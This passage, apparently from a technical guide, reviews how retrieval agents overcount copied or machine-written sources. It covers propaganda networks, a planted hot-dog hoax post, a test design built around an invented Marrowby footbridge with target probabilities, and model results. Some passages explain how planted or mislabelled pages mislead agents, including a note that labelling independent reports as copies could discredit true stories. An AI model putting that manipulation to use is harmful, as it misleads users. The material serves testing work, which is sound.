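Retrieval-using agents also cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four agents 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran an AI-text detector on the pages they cited. The detector classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably underestimates, since the detector missed about 31% of the articles in a test set from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

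*RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a far higher figure for ChatGPT: 42.7% of the references it returned for the paper's own prompts in June 2026 were AI-generated. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about subjects that government sites cover extensively, and both Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues found relatively little AI text on such sites. A builder who wants to know the rate for a particular agent should therefore measure it on the questions its users ask.

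Some of these products may even favour machine-written pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues of Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results. On questions about topics such as health and money, the overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for each document's ranking.

### Three cases of answers built on bad pages

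In September 2025 Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, asked Perplexity for news about her field. Its answer described the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a change to Google's rankings that never happened. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that the answer had two citations, both to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The column argues that software at such agencies now publishes speculation about updates and uses other agencies' speculation as a source. It is unclear whether that happened here, because similar models could also have made similar guesses. In either case, having two citations made the update look confirmed.

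The same column describes an experiment from February 2026 that needed no copied pages. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, spent 20 minutes writing a post on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The single post presumably succeeded because no other page addressed the question, and even an agent that counted origins perfectly could have repeated the claim.

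Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with 885,279 articles. The company's language model, Grok, wrote or rewrote all of them, and took some whole from Wikipedia. According to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then using GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. The citations appeared in answers about obscure topics, not those where Grokipedia was already notorious for misleading articles.

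An agent that cites both encyclopedias for a fact may be citing one article twice. The copy can also be worse than the original. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist gave May 2021 as the date of her father's death and cited a 2017 magazine article, which could not have reported the death. An agent can catch an error like that by comparing the source's date with the event's, but only if it opens the source.

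### Networks that republish propaganda

Marketing agencies may repeat one another's material by accident, but some networks spread copies on purpose. The Pravda network, for example, is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Daily Declaration (2025), a commentary site, quotes a study that estimated the network's output at more than 10,000 articles a day, and probably far more because the sample left out some of the most active sites. A network that publishes this much could supply every result for a question that nobody else has written about.

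The latest large test of how often this misleads agents is fairly reassuring. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread in the preceding months. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

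The summaries above search results did worse. Overall, they debunked the stories more often than not, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. The summaries left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary lists of links did, while the chatbots did so less often than the lists did. That comparison is rough, because a list of links counted as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

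A NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), gave a similar result. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

These tests probably make the chatbots look more reliable than they usually are, because NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of each story that NPR used. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR's data are consistent with this for one product, Claude, whose failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did.

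A network of sites can fake a claim's origin as well as multiply copies of it. For example, pro-Russian sites spread a video that imitated the French magazine Le Point and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in Le Point, adding six paragraphs later that it could find no official confirmation. An agent that traced all the copies to Le Point would have correctly counted one origin but misidentified it.

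### What to expect on a page of results

None of these studies counted how many of ten search results share an origin, so any figure for a typical results page is an inference. The closest direct measurement is the audit of Yuanbao, in which a third of the answers cited one origin several times.

The 18.9% figure implies that about two in ten randomly chosen news articles have a near-copy somewhere. But the search results for a news question are all about one event, which brings copies together, although the search engine may remove some of them. If a news agency broke the story, its text could easily account for most of the ten results. For a how-to question, He and Govindan's data suggest that one or two of the ten results will come from mostly machine-written sites, and probably more now than in 2025. It is not known how many of those pages are rewrites of another result.

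Questions like the one about the bridge are likely to be the worst cases. Few people have any evidence about the answer, the pages come from the part of the web with the most AI text, and there may be no independent report to contradict a mistake.

The bridge calculation shows roughly how much these differences matter. If one in five pairs of such pages are an original and its copy, two pages that agree on 1931 justify a confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.845 if all were independent. If nine in ten pairs are, the justified confidence is 0.71, barely above the 0.70 for a single page. An agent that assumed the lower rate of copying everywhere would be reasonably calibrated on questions with many independent sources but overconfident on obscure ones, where users are least able to notice the mistake. A builder can better estimate the rate of copying by taking a few hundred answers from the agent's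 logs, sorting them by type of question, and tracing the cited pages by hand.

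## Designing a test for overcounting

A test for overcounting gives an agent the same evidence in one report and then in several, and measures how much its confidence rises. Economists and psychologists ran such tests on people before anyone ran them on language models, and much of their design also applies to AI agents.

### Experiments on people

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a hidden number in each of ten rounds and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each drew a noisy signal of the number. One group received the four signals separately. The other received the first computer's signal and three reports, each the average of that signal and one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three signals from the averages.

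In one round of a variant of the experiment, the signals were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. The group with overlapping reports received 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442.25 because every figure includes the 810. The median answer was 75 in the group with separate signals and 208.5 in the group with overlapping reports.

Enke and Zimmermann converted answers to a score, with 0 for fully allowing for the overlap and 1 for ignoring it. In the main version, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with separate signals. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, but in a simpler version of the task the median with overlapping reports fell to 0.00. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that most participants could do the arithmetic, and that directing their attention to the overlap strongly affected their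 answers. An agent that counts three short reports correctly may fail with thirty long ones, so a test should include both.

The median hides large differences between people. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% had scores near 0 and 83% had scores around 0.79. An agent's average could also combine items it handles perfectly with items where it ignores the copying, so a builder should look at the score for each item.

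In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) used prose, which is closer to what an agent reads. Their 240 participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles each cited a different expert for one group and cited a single expert in all four for the other. A control group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the control group, ratings were 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times.

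Yousif and colleagues then tested other explanations. Participants could pick the cited experts from a list, so they had noticed the repetition. Journalists might have vetted the expert before citing him, so a second experiment used essays by students and put the same six facts in every favourable essay. Ratings rose by 12 points with four sources and 11 with one. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources were more believable than articles sharing one. Their ratings still rose by 20 points with different sources and 14 with a shared one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 80 people, that comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

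The illusion nearly disappeared when the articles concerned a bear on a school campus. Ratings rose by 23 points when four students reported seeing the bear, but by only 4 when four articles quoted one student. An agent might also treat eyewitness reports and expert forecasts differently, which is a reason to test it on several topics.

Replications have had mixed results. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes a later Australian study whose first experiment reproduced the illusion. *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in the replication register of the open-science group FORRT, lists one attempt, which failed. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) analysed 176 student projects, including this one, and found that only 49% succeeded, so one failure is hard to interpret.

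The number of reports also matters. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, it levelled off when every post cited the same expert but kept rising when each cited a new one. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result. A test that stops at three or four reports could therefore miss a difference that shows up at ten.

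### Six conditions for an agent

A test for agents can combine the exact target from the number experiment with the prose from the news experiment. It needs at least six conditions, all built from the same item.

This example and its figures are invented. The Marrowby footbridge opened in either 1931 or 1932. According to the agent's prompt, both years are equally likely beforehand, each witness remembers the year correctly 70% of the time, and the witnesses' mistakes are independent. In the one-report condition, a newspaper quotes a retired engineer who remembers the year as 1931. The agent has to give the probability that the bridge opened in 1931.

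| Condition | Target | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.50 | | What the model believes beforehand |
| One report | 0.70 | No report | The weight of one origin |
| Three verbatim copies | 0.70 | One report | The effect of repetition |
| Three rewrites | 0.70 | Three verbatim copies | The effect of varied wording |
| Three independent reports | 0.927 | Three rewrites | The effect of separate evidence |
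| Three verbatim copies, lineage stated | 0.70 | Three verbatim copies | The effect of pointing out the common origin |

The rewrites and the independent reports should differ as little as possible. One way to do this is to write three articles in different words, then use them for both sets and change only the source each one cites. The rewrites all credit the newspaper's interview with the engineer, while each independent report cites its reporter's own interview with a different person.

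Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.90 after reading the three copies. In log-odds, that is 2.20, while the targets are 0.85 for one origin and 2.54 for three. The agent's log-odds have therefore risen by (2.20 − 0.85)/(2.54 − 0.85), or about 80%, of the increase that only independent reports would justify. This calculation applies Enke and Zimmermann's score to log-odds. On the probability scale, where the effects of independent evidence don't add, the figure would be 88%.

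An agent can also be overconfident without overcounting. If it answers 0.90 to a single report and 0.90 to three copies, repetition has had no effect, but the agent trusts one report too much. A second score corrects for this by using the agent's own answers in place of the targets. Suppose the agent answers 0.80 to one report, 0.90 to three copies and 0.95 to three independent reports. Measured in log-odds, the copies have produced 52% of the gain that independent reports produce. If the agent's answers to one report and to three independent reports are almost equal, the ratio is meaningless, and the builder should report the answers themselves.

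The target of 0.70 is fair only if the agent has some way to tell that the reports share an origin. A builder can still include rewrites with every credit removed to see how copying affects the agent, but an answer above 0.70 on those is not necessarily a reasoning error.

Shao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the model everything it needs to calculate the answer: the prior probability, the reliability of the reports, the strength of the dependence and the origin of each report. A wrong answer then shows a failure to weigh evidence, not a bad guess about how reliable newspapers are. Ordinary web pages never provide these figures, so a test builder also needs a version of each item without them. That version has no exact correct answer, but the score based on the agent's own answers still works.

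### Ruling out other explanations

A model that already knows when a bridge opened may ignore the reports, so the items need invented people, places and events. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents, using questions about fictional events. Without any documents, the models answered only 1% to 3% correctly. Even with invented names, a model may still favor 1931 over 1932 as the year a footbridge opened. Swapping the two years in half the items cancels this out.

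A prompt with three copies is also longer than a prompt with one report. Metales and colleagues controlled for length by placing three copies among seven reports about other claims, which made the prompt as long as one with ten copies. Adding reports about other claims can also make a one-report prompt as long as the others.

Outlet names need a separate control because a model may respond to the number of publishers rather than the number of reports. Metales and colleagues gave their models three copies under either one outlet's name or three different outlets' names, and the number of names made a large difference for the two smaller models. In the main conditions, the builder should use invented outlets and rotate their names across items so that no name always appears on the copies.

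Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found in *What Counts as Evidence?* that changing only the order of presentation shifted one model's choices by 44 percentage points. Shao and colleagues shuffle the order of the reports, along with their labels and senders.

Wording is harder to control, because independent reports differ more than copies do. Shao and colleagues take a set of six reports and replace one with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another report from the same source. Comparing the original set with the one containing the copy measures how much weight the model gives to a new report. The copy and the paraphrase should have the same effect, so any difference between them is due to wording.

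Independent documents may also state the answer more plainly. Ross and colleagues found that adding documents of different genres, such as news and blogs, raised the share of correct answers by 17% to 47%, while adding copies and paraphrases made no significant difference. To check whether the benefit came from an added document that contained the exact answer, they repeated the test on 252 questions for which none did, and the benefit remained. Their study measured correct answers to undisputed questions, so it does not show whether copies make a model too confident. Still, the result is a reason for every report in an overcounting test to state the year equally clearly. The builder should also check that each rewrite keeps the year and adds no new evidence.

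A probability is a better measure than a yes-or-no answer, which hides a rise in confidence from 0.55 to 0.95 but turns a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 into a change of mind. If the agent can only choose between fixed answers, the builder should add an "unsure" option, as Metales and colleagues did in a second run, and count unfinished answers separately. One of their models, phi4, sometimes reached the length limit before giving a verdict, and all 35 cases involved five or ten reports. Counting these as rejections made large numbers of copies look less persuasive than they were.

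To find out how much a report mattered, the builder can remove it and run the item again. Asking the agent which document convinced it is no substitute for this test. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment in which duplicating a document changed which documents the model credited but not the share of correct answers.

Using the same items in every condition prevents a few easy or hard items from distorting the comparison. The test also needs enough items to give precise estimates. With 80 claims per condition, the acceptance rates that Metales and colleagues measured had margins of error of up to 11 percentage points.

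### Noticing a common origin and using it

An agent may overcount because it failed to notice that the reports share an origin, or because it noticed and gave them full weight anyway. The builder needs to ask the agent two questions to find out which. The first, which has a right answer, is which reports are based on the same person's evidence. The second is how probable it is that the bridge opened in 1931.

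The questions belong in separate conversations, since asking about origins could prompt the agent to take them into account. Zhang and colleagues did this with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. They tested whether a model used a feature of a scenario by changing that feature and checking whether the model's choice changed. For instance, they compared two speakers who relay the same observation with two who relay separate observations.

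In the researchers' clearest result, several models identified which of two sources had been more accurate in the past almost every time. Yet when the researchers swapped the sources' records, the effect on these models' choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. A high score on recognising that sources share an origin would therefore be no evidence that an agent discounts copies.

Asking both questions in one conversation is still useful as an extra condition, because any improvement shows how much a reminder helps. When Yousif and colleagues asked people to name the sources before rating the claim, ratings still rose by 11 points with one repeated expert, compared with 14 for different experts. Some participants may have partly discounted the repetition, but this showed only after the researchers excluded the most extreme answers.

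The wording of the lineage note matters too. Metales and colleagues tried both a sentence stating that all the reports were reprints and "are one source" and a table listing each report's original source without comment. The sentence comes close to telling the agent how to count, so the table is a better test of whether the agent can draw the conclusion itself.

### From pasted documents to a live search

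In the tests by Metales and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, the models received all the reports in the prompt. A live agent also decides what to search for, which results to open and when to stop, and copies can mislead it at each of these steps.

The builder can test this with a private search index of the planted pages and a few hundred unrelated ones. The agent must have no access to the open web, because it would find nothing about Marrowby there and might conclude that the pages are fake. The search tool should return the same fields as the real one, and the ranking of the planted pages should vary between runs. The index must include the origin and the kinds of clues that real pages sometimes contain, such as a credit at the foot of the blog post or a link to the newspaper. Each item needs several runs because a live agent may search differently each time.

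The log should record every query, its results, the pages the agent opened, and whether the agent reached the origin. It should also save the text that entered the model's context, because filters and summaries may have removed the credit line. The builder can then paste that text into a fresh prompt without search tools. If the agent is just as overconfident there, better searching alone will not solve the problem. If the credit line never reached the context, the builder should fix the search or the filter first.

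Copies may also make an agent stop searching too early. To test this, the builder can plant an independent page that gives 1932, such as a transcript of the opening-day programme, where only a second search is likely to find it. If the agent finds this page less often after seeing three copies than after seeing one report, the copies have caused it to miss evidence, and it could be wrong even though it correctly weighed everything it read.

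The builder should ask for the final probability only after the agent has answered, so that the request cannot influence the search. Someone who does not know which condition produced the answer should check its wording separately. An agent might give a probability of 0.70 and still write that "multiple sources confirm" the date, and most users will see only that sentence.

The main comparison should include every run in each condition, regardless of which sources the agent opened. Runs in which the agent opened the origin are not a fair sample, because the agent may have searched more carefully on easier items.

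A live test can also measure accuracy without an exact target for each answer. Shao and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the truth Y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If b is the correct probability given the evidence, the expected score is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

Suppose the builder makes the engineer wrong in 30% of the items. An agent that always answers 0.70 when shown copies of his report will have the lowest possible expected score, 0.21. One that always answers 0.90 will have 0.25, and the extra 0.04 comes from its overconfidence. When the builder compares two versions of an agent on the same items, the unavoidable 0.21 cancels out, so the difference in scores shows which version is closer to the correct probability. Individual outcomes are noisy, so this comparison takes many more items than a test with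 known targets.

### Testing for over-discounting

An agent that ignores every report after the first will get a perfect score on copies, but the three independent reports will reveal the problem. If the agent answers 0.80 when the target is 0.927, it has made only about a third of the gain it should have. The builder should report this figure next to the overcounting score and never average the two, because that could hide a serious failure in either direction.

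The independent reports should include some that look like copies. For example, three reporters who interviewed different people might all write "The bridge opened in 1931", or three newspapers with one owner might each send their own reporter. It is also useful to add a false note that calls independent reports reprints, even though their text describes three separate interviews. An agent that drops to 0.70 in this case is trusting the note over the text. In a live test, these reports can go into the same private index, with the evidence for their independence on the pages.

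Discounting too much can cause larger errors than discounting too little. In one condition of the test by Shao and colleagues, two sources each issue three reports whose errors are all independent, so every report deserves full weight. If a rule uses only the first report from each source, its average squared difference from the correct probability is 0.0447. When all the reports from each source are copies, a rule that counts every report in full has an average squared difference of 0.0296. These figures depend on the test's settings, including reports that are right 65% of the time, but they show that a builder cannot assume discounting is the safe choice.

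The test should also include reports that are only partly dependent. Suppose three historians separately read the same faded programme, which has an 81% chance of giving the right year, and each has an 82% chance of reading it correctly. Each report then has about a 70% chance of being right, as in the other conditions, and if all three say 1931, the probability that 1931 is correct is about 0.80. An agent that treats all reports as either copies or independent will answer 0.70 if it takes these for copies and 0.927 if it takes them for independent.

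## What the tests show about current models

Experiments on whether language models overcount copies have produced very different results. At one extreme, a small model that read three reprints accepted most of the false claims it saw. At the other, two recent models calculated the weight of dependent reports almost perfectly. The experiments differ most in how much the researchers told the models about where the reports came from.

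### Reports with no stated origin

In the experiment by Metales and colleagues with claims about invented people, four models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so the results show how persuasive the reports were rather than how well the models detect lies. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. All copies were identical, and in every column except the last, the reports carried the names of different invented outlets.

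| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies from one outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 0% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 61% |

When shown three copies of a report instead of one, Llama 3.2 changed its verdict from false to true on 52 claims and never changed it the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash could hardly give more true verdicts, because it already judged nearly every claim true from one report.

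For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, with 22 verdicts changing to true and 12 to false. But the forced choice between true and false probably hid an effect. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as well, the same model called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. With three different wordings, it called all the claims true.

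Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length may partly explain the drop for Llama 3.2, which accepted only 40% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% in the same arrangement. Identical text may itself make some models less likely to accept a claim. Phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% when the three copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets. A test that used only ten copies would have made both models look more resistant than they are.

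The last column suggests that Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets rather than to repetition itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found nearly the opposite. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed on one fact, such as a date of birth. Each model had to choose between the two values, and the researchers measured how far its probabilities moved when they attributed each table to a source.

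When each side had one table, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then tested a government agency against social media users in three ways.

| Evidence against the agency | Average shift towards the users' value, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 |
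| One table that credits both users | 6.2 |

The models kept the agency's value when shown one table, but every model switched to the users' value in both arrangements with two tables. Adding a second name had little effect compared with adding a second copy of the text, which had a large effect even when the same user had supplied both copies.

Llama 3.2 3B took part in both studies. It rejected every claim that one outlet had repeated three times, yet it followed one user's repeated table over an agency's. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a model deciding whether to believe a claim can reject it, while a model that must pick one of two values needs a way to break the tie and can use repetition. Metales and colleagues also used a compressed version of the model, which may behave a little differently. Even for the same model, a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

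Both of those studies used invented subjects. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web pages about 1,635 contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 15,058 documents with the web addresses and dates removed. For 200 of the questions, Naphade took the answer a model gave without documents and then added up to ten documents that opposed it. In one condition the documents were all different, and in the other they were all a language model's rewrites of a single document.

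| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by rewrites | Distinct documents needed | Rewrites needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns average only the questions on which the model changed its answer. When distinct documents changed an answer, they did so after fewer documents than rewrites did, but rewrites changed more answers overall. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents had changed more answers after the model had read one or two, and rewrites had changed more after that.

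Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. That may be right, but the rewrites may have had more influence than the distinct documents partly because there were more of them. GroupQA has on average fewer than five documents on each side of a question, whereas a language model can produce as many rewrites as the experiment needs. The distinct documents may also have shared origins, since nobody traced their sources. And because the questions are contested, changing an answer after reading several opposing documents is not necessarily a mistake.

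The effect of repetition weakened when the model had first read one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and the influence of additional rewrites declined faster than that of additional distinct documents. Only Llama 3.1 70B showed this consistently, and in some cases rewrites still had more influence on the smaller models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability by less than half a point, but the models had already answered by then and may simply have used the reasoning to defend their answers.

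Copies had less effect in the experiment by Ross and colleagues than in the other tests. Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered 1,900 questions about fictional events, using up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five rewrites. With five documents of different genres, it was right 87.8% of the time.

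This is consistent with the other results, because nothing in the documents contradicted the answer. The model only had to find it, and if it missed the answer in the first copy, it would probably miss it in the fifth. The document's genre mattered much more. The four models averaged 80% correct with a single encyclopedia-style document and 53% with a single social media post, although a stronger model had found the answer in all of these documents.

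### Reports with a stated lineage

Telling a model where reports came from tests whether it takes a common origin into account once it knows of one. Metales and colleagues added a table of sources to some prompts. The table listed the same wire story as the source of all three copies, so acceptance should have been about the same as after one report.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies with the table |
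|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 1% |

None of the four models came close to weighting the copies correctly. The two small models still gave them too much weight, and phi4 hardly responded to the table. The two Gemini models overcorrected, giving three labelled copies much less weight than one unlabelled report.

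Labels lowered models' acceptance of a story more than they raised it. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. When they falsely labelled identical copies as independent, no model's acceptance rose significantly. An attacker would therefore gain little from labelling copies as independent, but might discredit a true story by labelling separate reports as copies.

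All four models are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones on prose scenarios about questions such as where an item was or who had custody of it. The researchers told the models whether the reports came from one original observation or from separate ones. In their main design, they varied this along with two other features: each source's past record (seven or four correct reports out of eight) and how clearly the current evidence identified the item. They measured how many percentage points each feature moved the model's choice between two answers.

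Among the five models the paper classes as proprietary, the effect of independence ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol to 70.2 for GPT-5.4. It was 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 26.9 for Kimi K2.6 and 18.3 for Grok 4.3. Some open models showed almost no effect, including Qwen3.8-27B at 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately set no correct answer for these choices, because the scenarios don't say how to weigh a good record against independent observations, so this is not a ranking from worst to best. Taken at face value, a record of four correct reports out of eight on two-way questions is no better than chance, which makes the source's observations worthless however independent they are. But someone who thinks eight reports are too few to judge by could reasonably give independence more weight.

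GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.7 illustrates the problem, because the past records alone moved its choices by 94.3 points and left very little room for any other feature to affect them. A choice between two answers also hides smaller changes in confidence.

A second set of scenarios in the same benchmark better isolates the effect of copying. The researchers began with one report, then repeated it, then had a second speaker relay the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. Only the last step adds evidence, so a model that discounts copies correctly should respond only to that step.

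| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Each figure is the change in the model's choices, in percentage points, from one step to the next. GPT-5.4 comes closest to the ideal pattern. The two steps that added no evidence moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 27.0 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. GPT-6 Sol has the opposite fault, since repeating a report moved its choices 23 points in the other direction.

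GPT-6 Sol went from 0.7 points in the main design to 42.3 here, and Qwen3.5-27B went from 8.7 to 58.7. Both models can use the difference between shared and separate observations, but whether they do depends on what else the scenario contains. A builder who tests an agent on one kind of scenario can therefore expect some different results on others.

Medicine has a natural version of this test, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) started with the main report of the STRIVE trial. It kept the medical claim fixed and added either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from ARISE, a separate trial. Each trial has its own registration number, so a model can tell which papers come from the same trial.

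Models that recognised that two papers reported the same trial could still give the second paper too much credit. Grouping the papers by trial in the prompt affected models differently. A second paper is harder to weigh than a reprint. A longer follow-up of the same patients may deserve some credit because it contains new observations, but it doesn't deserve full credit, because any flaw in how the trial selected those patients affects both papers.

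Shao and colleagues discuss two related studies. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao and colleagues compared models' answers with the exact probability for a set of independent sensors. They found that adding statements about sources to the prompt could reduce the influence of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is small compared with the 0.85 that a report with 70% reliability should add. *When Repetition Becomes Evidence*, an anonymous conference submission, found overcounting in systems where several agents share the work of retrieving and answering.

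### Every number disclosed

Even when the reports' lineage is stated, a model must still estimate how reliable the reports are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Shao and colleagues removed that need by putting all the necessary probabilities in the prompt.

The test generates simple cases in which a claim is either true or false. Two independent sources each form one view of the claim, and each source issues three reports of its view. A source can be wrong, and a report can also misstate the source's view. In the bridge example, a source would be an engineer who remembers the opening, and the reports would be three articles by journalists who interviewed him separately and sometimes wrote down the wrong year.

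Every report is right 65% of the time, but the researchers vary where the errors come from. If the engineer makes them all, the three articles are always wrong together and count as one piece of evidence. If the journalists make them all, each article counts separately. The dependence, δ, is the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source.

The weight of three agreeing reports follows from Bayes' rule. Write a for the probability that the source is right and e for the probability that a report garbles the source's view. If the claim is true, all three reports will say so either because the source was right and no report garbled it, or because the source was wrong and every report did. If the claim is false, the same two routes lead to three reports that call it true, but with a and 1 − a exchanged. The likelihood ratio is therefore

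[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³].

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. The ratio is about 2.87, and its logarithm is 1.05. A single report adds the logarithm of 0.65/0.35, or 0.62, so the three together are worth 1.70 reports. The last column of the table gives the correct probability when the source's three reports agree, the odds start even and there is no other evidence.

| Dependence δ | Source is right | Report garbles it | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total weight | Correct probability |
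|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

The third report adds much less than the second when errors are partly shared. Once two journalists agree on what the engineer said, a third can do little but confirm it, and none of them can correct errors in his memory. If two reports from a source agree and the third contradicts them, the contradiction cancels one of the agreeing pair, so the three count as exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

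Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such cases to four commercial models without telling them how to count. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. Both also correctly treated paraphrases like verbatim copies. Their answers differed by at most 0.0006 between cases where one report was replaced with a verbatim copy of another and cases where it was replaced with a paraphrase.

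The two cheaper models made opposite errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. It counted them as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 reports as dependence rose, where the correct weights are 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1. At full dependence, it counted the three copies as almost three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports. It repeated the starting probability in more than half of its answers, and on average the evidence moved its log-odds only about 28% as far as it should have.

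Two older open models also overcounted when the reports were fully dependent. Qwen2.5 32B gave three matching reports a weight of 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B gave them 5.5. Starting from even odds, a weight of 5.5 gives a probability of about 0.97. The correct probability is 0.65.

The large and small models ran with different settings, so size alone may not explain the difference in their results. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku ran with its thinking mode off and Luna with no reasoning effort. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer, and this seems to have helped. In a later run on 998 of the cases, the researchers told it to write only the answer. Its average output fell from 189 tokens, or word fragments, to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. Turning off reasoning to save money may therefore make an agent less able to discount copies.

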